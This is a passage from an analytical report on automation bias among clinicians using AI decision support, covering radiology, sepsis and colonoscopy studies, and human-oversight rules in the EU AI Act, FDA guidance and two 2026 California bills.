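| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the table doesn't show how much right suggestions helped and how much wrong ones hurt. If very experienced radiologists would have been correct 65% of the time unaided, for instance, the help from right suggestions would account for about half of the 37-point gap. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

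A smaller study did include an unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced group completely, though 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

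Errors of omission matter more for a patient whose monitor has raised no alert. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked cancer cases as negative. Eye tracking showed they also looked at those cases less.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This is the example closest to a bedside monitor. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians deferred to the computer much less than Dratsch and colleagues found, but these errors affected real patients.

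### Sepsis treatment advice in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care often have to decide whether to raise a septic patient's blood pressure with fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians use advice on this decision. The researchers rebuilt a well-known model called the AI Clinician, trained it on the records of 18,143 patients, and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians, most of them senior physicians.

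On a video call, each clinician thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four real past patients. For one patient they had no AI advice. For the others they saw the AI's recommendation alone, with a chart of the measurements that had influenced it most, or with a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

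Without seeing the advice, clinicians chose the same treatment as the model 33% of the time. With the advice, they did so about 42% of the time, whether or not they got an explanation. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions.

The average was small, but clinicians used the advice in very different ways. Seven ignored it throughout. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and otherwise dismissed it. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve, whom the researchers describe as negotiating, often took one part of the advice and left the rest, for example by giving the recommended vasopressor but adding fluids. The advice had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI.

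The AI may also have pushed some clinicians toward treatments that neither the model nor most of their colleagues favored. Agreement with the majority of the senior physicians fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it, but of the 36 decisions that differed from that majority, only 6 fully matched the model's recommendation. The drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, a hospital that only counted how often its doctors followed the software would miss it.

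Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so none of this can confidently be called automation bias. But clinicians were more open to advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. One followed the model because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Deferring in such cases is reasonable if the model is good, but a bad model would then cause most of its harm in uncertain cases, where colleagues are also least likely to notice a mistake.

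Eleven of the 24 said they would have wanted to examine the patient further, for example with an ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart improved the circulation. A doctor in a real unit can do that before deciding whether to override the advice.

### When the recommended dose is dangerous

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluids and vasopressors. A screen then displayed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and the doctor chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with an extreme under- or overdose of at least one of the drugs.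 The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers' headline figure of 92% also counts cases in which the doctor did not stop the unsafe dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, about 6 of them without asking anyone for help.

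The 92% figure is based on the assumption that the senior colleague would have said no, which the study didn't test. It also slightly overstates the doctors' ability to recognize bad advice, because they had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice. That share rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, which is good evidence that unsafe advice made doctors more cautious. Asking a colleague is the most promising form of help in the experiment, although at night the senior colleague may be asleep or with another patient. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

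Stopping 29% of the safe recommendations could matter more in practice than in the simulation. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the simulation, only about 3 of every 100 stopped recommendations would be unsafe. Patients whose safe recommendations were stopped would get the doctor's own choice of dose, which may be just as good, but the hospital would lose much of whatever benefit the system offered.

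Advice could also affect doctors who rejected it. After seeing the screen, doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. Unsafe recommendations moved vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe ones, probably because the unsafe doses were so far from the doctors' own choices. For fluids, safe advice moved doses more. Doctors who did not ask for help seemed less swayed by unsafe advice than those who did. A log of overrides would record a doctor's rejection of a dangerous dose as a success, even if she then prescribed more than she had planned.

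In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. This failed 95% of the time, but two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead. In Adam Hart's dispute in Nevada, the pressure came from a colleague in charge of the shift. The experiment did not test that kind of pressure, which a junior nurse would presumably find harder to resist.

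Doctors would probably catch fewer unsafe recommendations in a real unit. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors also knew nobody had tested the system on current patients, and they had no time pressure and only one patient to think about.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Automation bias in these experiments lasts for one decision. Long reliance on a system would be a more lasting problem if it made clinicians perform worse without the system.

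The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 began routinely using AI to mark possible growths on the video. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after that date. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be trivial or serious.

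Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suggested that overreliance was part of the cause. The study can't establish this because it was a before-and-after comparison, and other things at the centers could have changed over the same winter. The patients before and after were also different people, though a clear association with AI exposure remained after statistical adjustment. According to Scimex, the researchers acknowledged the limits of an observational study. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered only September 2021 to March 2022. A few months is a short time to lose a skill, so some of the doctors may have just been paying less attention.

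A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

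| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. Since the AI didn't help them find more polyps, they may never have relied on it much, and so may have had little reason to lose skill.

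This trial wasn't randomized either, and it is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish result. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The mix of patients also changed, which matters because in the first two phases, doctors found a polyp of this size in 56% of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

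AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results when working independently. Differences in talent could explain this, because there were so few doctors and they were not randomly assigned. The evidence on colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and nobody has shown that nurses lose the ability to recognize a deteriorating patient after years of working with alerts.

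The possibility still matters for a hospital that wants to be able to suspend a system. Suppose a ward's nurses notice 70 of every 100 deteriorating patients by themselves, and 80 with the software. A few years later the software has become less accurate, and the nurses notice only 65 with it. If they would still notice 70 without it, the hospital should switch it off. If their own rate has dropped to 60, switching it off would mean missing another five patients. Management has the authority to switch it off in both cases, but in the second it would have to keep a poor system running until the nurses had regained their skill. If the hospital had also cut routine checks because of the system, as Houston Methodist did with its wearable sensor, it would need to restore them first, and might not have the staff.

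### The evidence for each remedy

#### Explanations

Software can display the reasons for its advice so that clinicians can tell when those reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this approach in a 2023 study in *JAMA* by showing clinicians predictions from diagnostic models they had deliberately biased. The explanations did not undo the harm from the biased predictions.

The intensive care experiments suggest why. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 19 of 38 doctors in the simulation whose eye movements were recorded. The doctors looked at the AI screen much more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. But they looked at the explanations only slightly more, and the sample was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.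 They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often. Presumably they could tell that a dose was absurd without an explanation.

The same doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the chart of influential measurements increased the AI's effect on clinicians' confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, but did not make them agree with the advice more often. A hospital that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations could easily conclude that explanations made the system safer.

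Studies that do report a benefit need careful reading. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made people agree with it more would have improved their accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%). In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

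Telling a ward nurse that a patient's breathing rate has risen to 30 breaths a minute may help more than showing a chart of how much the breathing rate contributed to a risk score, because the nurse can check the rate by counting.

#### Confidence displays

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that software could show the probability of each of its outputs. Limongi likewise wants alerts to display how uncertain they are. Neither tested the proposal. Sivaraman and colleagues came closest by showing clinicians a ranking of treatments in which several options had similar scores. Clinicians rated cases with this ranking as harder than cases without AI, which might be a sign of useful doubt, but the ranking didn't change how often they agreed with the model.

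Deterioration scores already look like a measure of confidence, which helps a nurse only if the scores are accurate for her hospital's patients. The sepsis thresholds at Michigan and Emory differed too much for her to assume that they are. A precise but wrong probability could make automation bias worse.

#### Forming a judgment first

A doctor who writes down her own conclusion before seeing the advice can compare the two, but she may still abandon a correct conclusion. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment in which general practitioners chose a drug, saw wrong advice, and in a significant number of cases switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The doctors in the intensive care simulation also chose a dose first, and still let about 13 unsafe recommendations through. Because all of them chose first, the study can't show whether doing so helped.

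In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees read mammograms before and after seeing AI output and explained any changes. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes just because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording clinicians' judgments before they see AI output makes such changes visible, which would help a hospital notice when its staff defer too much.

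A ward can't use this method for most alerts, because the alert is often the reason the nurse goes to the patient. The ward could use the method on scheduled rounds by hiding the deterioration score until the nurse has recorded whether she is worried about the patient.

#### Training and accountability

Most of the students in the prescribing experiment followed the false alerts, even though they had watched an instructional video and knew that alerts could be wrong. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success, including training people about the bias, letting them experience system failures, and prompting them to check. In some experiments, people looked at all the information they needed and still didn't notice that the system was wrong.

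The effect of a bad experience may also wear off. Some of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said a mistake had made them read alerts properly for a while before they went back to clicking through them. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the system's limits and on the law might have protected the two doctors who gave in to the nurse, but they did not test this.

Dratsch also suggested making people feel accountable for their decisions. On a ward, the effect depends on what staff expect to be blamed for. Melissa Beebe, for example, obeyed an alert she thought was wrong because she feared discipline. More accountability of that kind would make nurses more likely to obey the software.

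#### Practice without the system

Regular practice without AI may help clinicians keep their skills, but none of these studies compared clinicians who had such practice with clinicians who did not. In the Polish study, doctors' detection rate fell even though they continued to perform some colonoscopies without AI, but it might have fallen further without that practice.

Turning off alerts for real patients so that nurses can practice would be hard to justify if the alerts work. Simulated patients avoid that problem. The scheduled rounds with hidden scores would avoid it too, because the software could still send an urgent alert while the nurse was deciding.

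### What does not transfer to ward monitoring

A radiologist reading a mammogram is already looking for cancer and has most of what she needs in the image, whereas a nurse with five patients must first decide whom to look at. When the software flags nothing, the nurse may make an error of omission by never going into the room, which no experiment with images can measure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* similarly cautions that, even within imaging, results from mammograms and X-rays may not apply to sonographers, because nobody has yet given them wrong suggestions while they were scanning a patient.

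A radiologist usually gives one answer per image, whereas a nurse can return in 20 minutes and see whether the patient has changed, which gives her another chance to catch a mistake. But she also has to stay attentive for 12 hours, while the doctors in the intensive care simulation needed about five minutes per patient and finished within an hour. Lyell and colleagues found that interruptions made no difference to automation bias, but their students came back to a half-finished prescription on the screen, a reminder that a nurse called away to another room doesn't have.

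The proportion of wrong advice in these experiments also differs from that on wards. The advice was wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, a third of the time in the intensive care simulation and in half of the prescribing scenarios with alerts. On many wards most alerts are false and staff learn to ignore them, so they probably obey alerts blindly less often than clinicians did in the mammography experiment. Patients the system misses are the greater worry, especially once a hospital has cut its false alerts, because, as Lyell and colleagues note, people are worse at noticing failures in highly accurate automation.

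Researchers could test this directly in a simulated ward like the one McFarlane and colleagues used. They could let one patient deteriorate without triggering an alert, and compare how long nurses took to notice with the system and without it. To be realistic, the simulation would have to last most of a shift, with many uneventful hours before the patient got worse.

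## The European Union's requirement that staff can stop the system

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets the strictest rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Manufacturers must make it possible for people to understand, overrule and stop these systems. For hospital monitoring, these duties won't apply until 2027 or 2028. The Act relies partly on people being aware of automation bias, but telling clinicians about this bias has done little to reduce it in experiments.

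### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's human oversight rule as amended to July 2026, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A manufacturer can build a safeguard into the product, such as a button, or specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as a daily check by a nurse. The people responsible for oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

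Staff must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior. For a sensor like the BioButton, this would include knowing that it doesn't measure blood oxygen or blood pressure. The system's accuracy is harder to know, because a manufacturer may know only how its model performed at the hospitals that supplied the data.

Staff must be able to *remain aware of automation bias*. This is the weakest of the five requirements, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A manufacturer might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. The wording describes over-relying on a system's "output", which plainly covers a nurse who obeys a wrong alert. It less clearly covers a nurse who doesn't look at a patient because the system has produced no alert.

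Staff must be able to *interpret the output correctly*. A sepsis score of 6 out of 100 looks low, but at Michigan it was high enough to trigger an alert. A nurse who sees only the number needs to know what it means and what threshold her hospital has set.

Under Article 14, staff must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. Disregarding the output is enough when the software only sends a message, but when it has already acted, staff need to be able to reverse the action. For example, if the software has called the emergency team, someone, possibly the team itself, would need a way to call the team off. The article doesn't address whether a hospital may discipline a nurse for using this power.

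Finally, staff must be able to intervene in the system or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a "safe state", a term the Act doesn't define.

### What the hospital has to do

Article 14 gives these abilities to the people assigned to oversee the system, who need not include the bedside nurse. The hospital chooses these people, and they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the rule for organizations that use high-risk systems.

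Authority is the condition hospitals are most likely to miss, for example by leaving the decision to stop a system to a committee that meets only on weekdays. Staff also need support. A nurse who is allowed to override alerts but has no physician to call when she does is in much the same position as Adam Hart in Nevada before a physician happened to overhear him.

Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they have to inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Michigan's committee voluntarily suspended its system in April 2020. It is uncertain whether a surge in alerts would have required suspension under this rule, because the surge alone didn't show that the alerts were wrong. The article doesn't specify what should replace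 a suspended system, although turning off a useful monitor also creates a risk.

Two other duties are relevant to disputes about alerts. Hospitals must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. An inquest can easily come later than that, so a hospital would be wise to keep the logs longer after any unexpected death. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace if the workers will be "subject to" it. A nurse could argue that she is subject to software that directs her work and records how fast she responds, while a hospital could reply that only the patients are subject to a patient monitor.

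Until Article 26 applies, the Act's only training requirement for hospitals is a much looser duty on AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this duty. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

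### Which monitoring systems count as high-risk

A monitoring system can become high-risk in two ways. In the first, the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and medical device law requires an outside assessment of the device before sale. A *notified body*, an organization that a government has authorized to check products, carries out this assessment. Software that monitors vital signs or informs decisions about diagnosis and treatment generally needs this assessment, so most sepsis and deterioration models sold as devices should qualify as high-risk.

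A system can also fall under the requirement if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that prioritizes emergency department patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A score that ranks patients already on a ward seems to fall outside the triage category, since nobody is triaging them as emergencies.

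| System | Probably high-risk? | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor with fixed alarm limits | No, because people wrote all its rules and it isn't AI under the Act | – |
| Deterioration or sepsis model that needs outside assessment as a device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that ranks emergency department patients without assessing them clinically | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
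| AI that only makes the ward's work more efficient | No, unless its failure would endanger patients | – |

The last row could cause disputes. The Omnibus excludes AI that hospitals use solely for efficiency or convenience, provided it is unrelated to safety, but includes any component whose failure would endanger health. A company selling AI that picks which nurse receives each alert from a medical alarm system might describe it as a way to balance workloads, but a patient would be in danger if the software sent a cardiac alarm to a nurse who had gone home.

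The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026 to help with such cases. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft classifies connected AI systems as one system, so a single module for a use listed in Annex III makes the whole system high-risk. An emergency triage module could therefore bring the other modules of a hospital platform under the Act.

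### The new dates and the proposal on medical devices

The Omnibus postponed both sets of rules because the technical standards that manufacturers need, and the national authorities that will supervise them, were not ready on time. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

Many monitors will be exempt from the rules for longer than the dates suggest. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new monitor in 2030 that lacks the stop function Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. This may cover some public hospitals, but not private ones.

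The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those cases, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements for manufacturers, including Article 14. It can't use this power to limit Article 26.

LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission made a separate, further-reaching proposal to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes the plan as making device law the primary framework.

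The Omnibus did this for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, called this "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought". The proposal on devices is still going through Parliament. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write AI rules tailored to devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, so devices remain in Section A, with the August 2028 date, unless Parliament and the national governments agree to change the law.

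The committee's point about hospitals matters because the Commission must copy the Act's design requirements, including those on human oversight, into machinery law, but doesn't have to copy Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, a ward monitor would still need a stop button, but the hospital might have no duty under EU law to give anyone the authority to press it.

### Why a stopped monitor isn't automatically safe

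The phrase "halt in a safe state" suits a machine tool. A lathe is dangerous because it moves. Once it has stopped, it can't injure anyone, so the operator can walk away and call a technician.

The main danger on a ward comes from the patient's condition rather than the monitor. A patient who is bleeding or developing sepsis is still in danger when the monitor stops, but staff no longer receive its warnings. A safe state for a monitor therefore has to include some other way of noticing that the patient is getting worse.

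Software that acts by itself can also do harm while it runs, as a lathe can. If it repeatedly sends the emergency team to stable patients, stopping those calls makes other patients safer. A good stop button should therefore let staff turn off the harmful part of the system while keeping the parts that still protect people running.

### Stopping one ward monitor

In a hypothetical ward, 24 patients each wear a patch that measures heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The readings appear on a screen, which sounds an alarm if any reading crosses a fixed limit. Software also combines the readings with the patient's record into a risk score. It alerts nurses by phone when the score passes one threshold and calls the rapid response team when it passes a higher one. One night, after an update, the scores of patients who seem well start to rise.

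| Part of the system | After the stop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic calls to the emergency team | Off | False calls take the team away from other patients |
| Alerts based on the score | Off | Staff can no longer tell which ones to trust |
| Score on the screen | Hidden | An old or wrong score could mislead staff |
| Calculation of the score | Continues in the background | The hospital needs the results to find the fault |
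| Patch readings and fixed-limit alarms | Continue | They don't depend on the score |
| Staff's own emergency button | Continues | Nurses must still be able to call the team |

If nobody sees the score and it triggers nothing, it can't affect a patient, though a strict reader might object that the system hasn't halted while the software is still calculating. The manufacturer would have to make sure that the hidden score didn't feed into another program.

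#### Who may press it

Any nurse should be able to stop the alerts for her own patient. The nurse in charge is a sensible choice to stop them for the whole ward because she can see that the patients are well and the scores are wrong, though she also has the strongest reason to want quiet. Requiring a second person's approval would guard against a stop made out of exhaustion, but the false calls would continue while she waited. It would be better for the stop to take effect immediately and for a named doctor on call to review it within, say, 15 minutes. That risk is tolerable here because the fixed-limit alarms still work. Stopping the software across the hospital affects far more patients, so the on-call person responsible for the system should make that decision.

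#### What must be shown

Every screen and phone that normally displays the score should show that it is off, since when, who stopped it and whom to call. A blank space isn't enough, because a nurse might take it to mean that the patient has no elevated risk. A frozen number is worse, because a score of 12 from two in the morning that is still on the screen at six could suggest that the patient has been stable. The message also needs to reach nurses who start work after the stop, and it should reappear until someone restores the system.

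#### What takes over

If only the score has failed, the fixed-limit alarms and the usual rounds may be enough until morning, with extra visits to patients the nurses are worried about. If the patches themselves are faulty, the fixed-limit alarms are unreliable too, and the nurses have to measure everything by hand.

Suppose nurses on a 24-patient ward normally check each patient every eight hours, because the patches monitor patients in between, and each check takes five minutes. That is 15 minutes of work an hour. With the patches off, the nurses check the four sickest patients every hour and the other 20 every four hours, which takes 20 + 25 = 45 minutes an hour. The ward needs an extra 30 minutes of nursing every hour, or half a nurse, for as long as the patches are off.

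If a hospital lacks the half of a nurse's time needed to check patients in the monitor's place, its staff can still stop the system, but the patients won't be in a safe state. The manufacturer can't supply the nurse, but its instructions can state which checks must replace the monitor. Article 26 of the AI Act would then require the hospital to follow those instructions, while leaving it free to decide how to organize its staff.

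### The objection that people can't do what the law expects

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, criticized laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found evidence suggesting that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human overseer creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

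Green was writing about governments, but his argument also applies to hospital wards. A nurse with five patients at three in the morning may have to decide whether to trust an alert. She can be blamed for failing to oversee the system if she follows a wrong alert, or for dismissing a logged warning if she overrides a correct one. The manufacturer can cite the manual that warned her about automation bias, and the hospital can cite the training it gave her, although neither had to make the decision.

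Article 14 partly answers Green's objection because it doesn't make human oversight the only protection. Its stated purpose includes dealing with risks that persist after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. An overseer is less of an excuse for a bad product if the law also prohibits selling it. But regulators could still accept a weak product more readily because a nurse is there to catch its mistakes.

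People do appear able to oversee AI in some cases. Doctors in the simulated intensive care unit stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, which were extreme, and the Michigan nurses noticed that their alerts had become unmanageable. People seem to be better at noticing absurd advice or too many alerts than a plausible mistake or a missing alert. A manufacturer that relies on staff to catch plausible mistakes or missing alerts needs to show that they can.

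Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the decision. For the ward monitor, a hospital could gather this evidence by staging false and missing alerts in a simulation and counting how many the staff caught. It could also measure the time from pressing the stop button to the first manual check of each patient.

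The Act could be read as requiring something like this, since Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the outside assessment of a medical device must cover that requirement. But an assessor might accept a stop button, a manual and a training plan. Much will depend on the technical standards. If they let manufacturers prove effective oversight with documents alone, Green's objection will still largely apply.

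### The American approach to advice under time pressure

The United States addresses the same problem by exempting some software from oversight only if health professionals can check its recommendations. Guidance on clinical decision support from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, explains which software counts as a medical device and which falls outside the agency's oversight. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a law that Congress passed in 2016. That law exempts software for health professionals if it does not analyze medical images or signals, works with medical information, supports or recommends rather than decides, and lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations.

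A patch that continuously measures a patient's heart rate fails the first condition, so it is a device regardless of what the nurse can review. The fourth condition matters more for scores that software calculates from the patient's record. The FDA recommends that such software include a plain-language explanation of how it reached its advice, what data its developers used, and which information about the patient is missing. A clinician should be able to reach her own conclusion without relying primarily on the software.

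The FDA doesn't think clinicians can realistically review the software's reasons when a decision is time-critical. A clinician who has to act within minutes may have no time to review them, however well the software presents them, and is more likely to follow its recommendation. Software for such decisions therefore still counts as a medical device, and the FDA's examples have included alerts for sepsis and stroke. Epic's first sepsis model nevertheless spread through American hospitals without FDA review, so the FDA's position doesn't guarantee that it reviews every alert of this kind.

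Automation bias was also one reason the FDA was earlier cautious about software that gives one answer instead of a list of options, because people may accept a single answer too readily. The agency relaxed this position in its January 2026 revision, which says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable if the clinician has time to check the answer, since adding inferior options wouldn't help her. But it means that perhaps nobody outside the company has tested whether clinicians notice when the answer is wrong.

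The guidance determines which products the FDA regulates. It doesn't require a stop button or tell hospitals whom to put in charge of one, so hospitals have to organize that themselves. On urgent alerts, the FDA's approach is closer to Green's point than Article 14 is. The FDA treats the clinician's lack of time as a reason to regulate the software, whereas Article 14 requires the manufacturer to equip her to oversee it, even though she may still have only a few minutes to do so.

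## California's two bills on clinical judgment and the right to override

In 2026 the California legislature passed two bills on how hospitals treat staff who must judge alerts. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, which requires hospitals to allow clinicians to use their own judgment. He vetoed AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, which would have prohibited employers from punishing staff for using that judgment. The right to override an alert is of little use to a nurse who expects to be disciplined for it. The California Nurses Association, part of National Nurses United, sponsored the first bill and co-sponsored the second. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac points out that clinicians keep their professional judgment under the new law but did not get protection for disagreeing with an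 algorithm.

### Which systems the bills cover

Both final texts define a clinical decision support system as an AI system that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. They exclude software for appointments, reminders and payments, as long as the work doesn't require a professional license.

To count as AI, a system has to infer from its input how to generate its output. Epic's sepsis model and deterioration index probably qualify, because their weights come from data on past patients. A bedside monitor that sounds an alarm at 120 heartbeats a minute probably doesn't, and neither does a warning score that a computer adds up from a published table.

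AB 2575 originally covered much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), describes a version that covered any computerized tool based on clinical guidelines, including a simple sepsis rule. Its ban on retaliation applied to "technology", meaning any hardware or software used for a medical or nursing purpose, which would have included bedside monitors. Under the final text, a nurse who overrode an alert would have needed to know whether a model or a fixed rule had produced it, which the message on her screen may not show.

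### What AB 1979 requires

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a system's output informs a patient's care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

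The law doesn't define reasonable steps. A hospital could plausibly point to a physician whom nurses can call about an alert, or to a protocol with exceptions. A hospital that required a treatment after every alert and allowed no exceptions would have trouble showing that its nurses could still exercise any judgment.

Bonta weakened the duty considerably to get the bill passed. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the April 9 version prohibited AI for any task that replaced a licensed professional's judgment. The April 23 version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would instead have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment before approving a decision based on it. The July 2 version required only "reasonable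 steps", and the Medical Board of California took a neutral position on it.

The change from *exercising* judgment to *retaining the ability* to exercise it weakens the duty. A hospital may comply even if a nurse accepts every alert without looking at the patient, because she is still able to disagree. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the duty as ensuring that the provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is closer to the April version than to the final one. Hospitals can at least fulfill the weaker duty. When a doctor agrees with the software, it is hard to tell whether she thought about it first, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that a hospital could make her do so.

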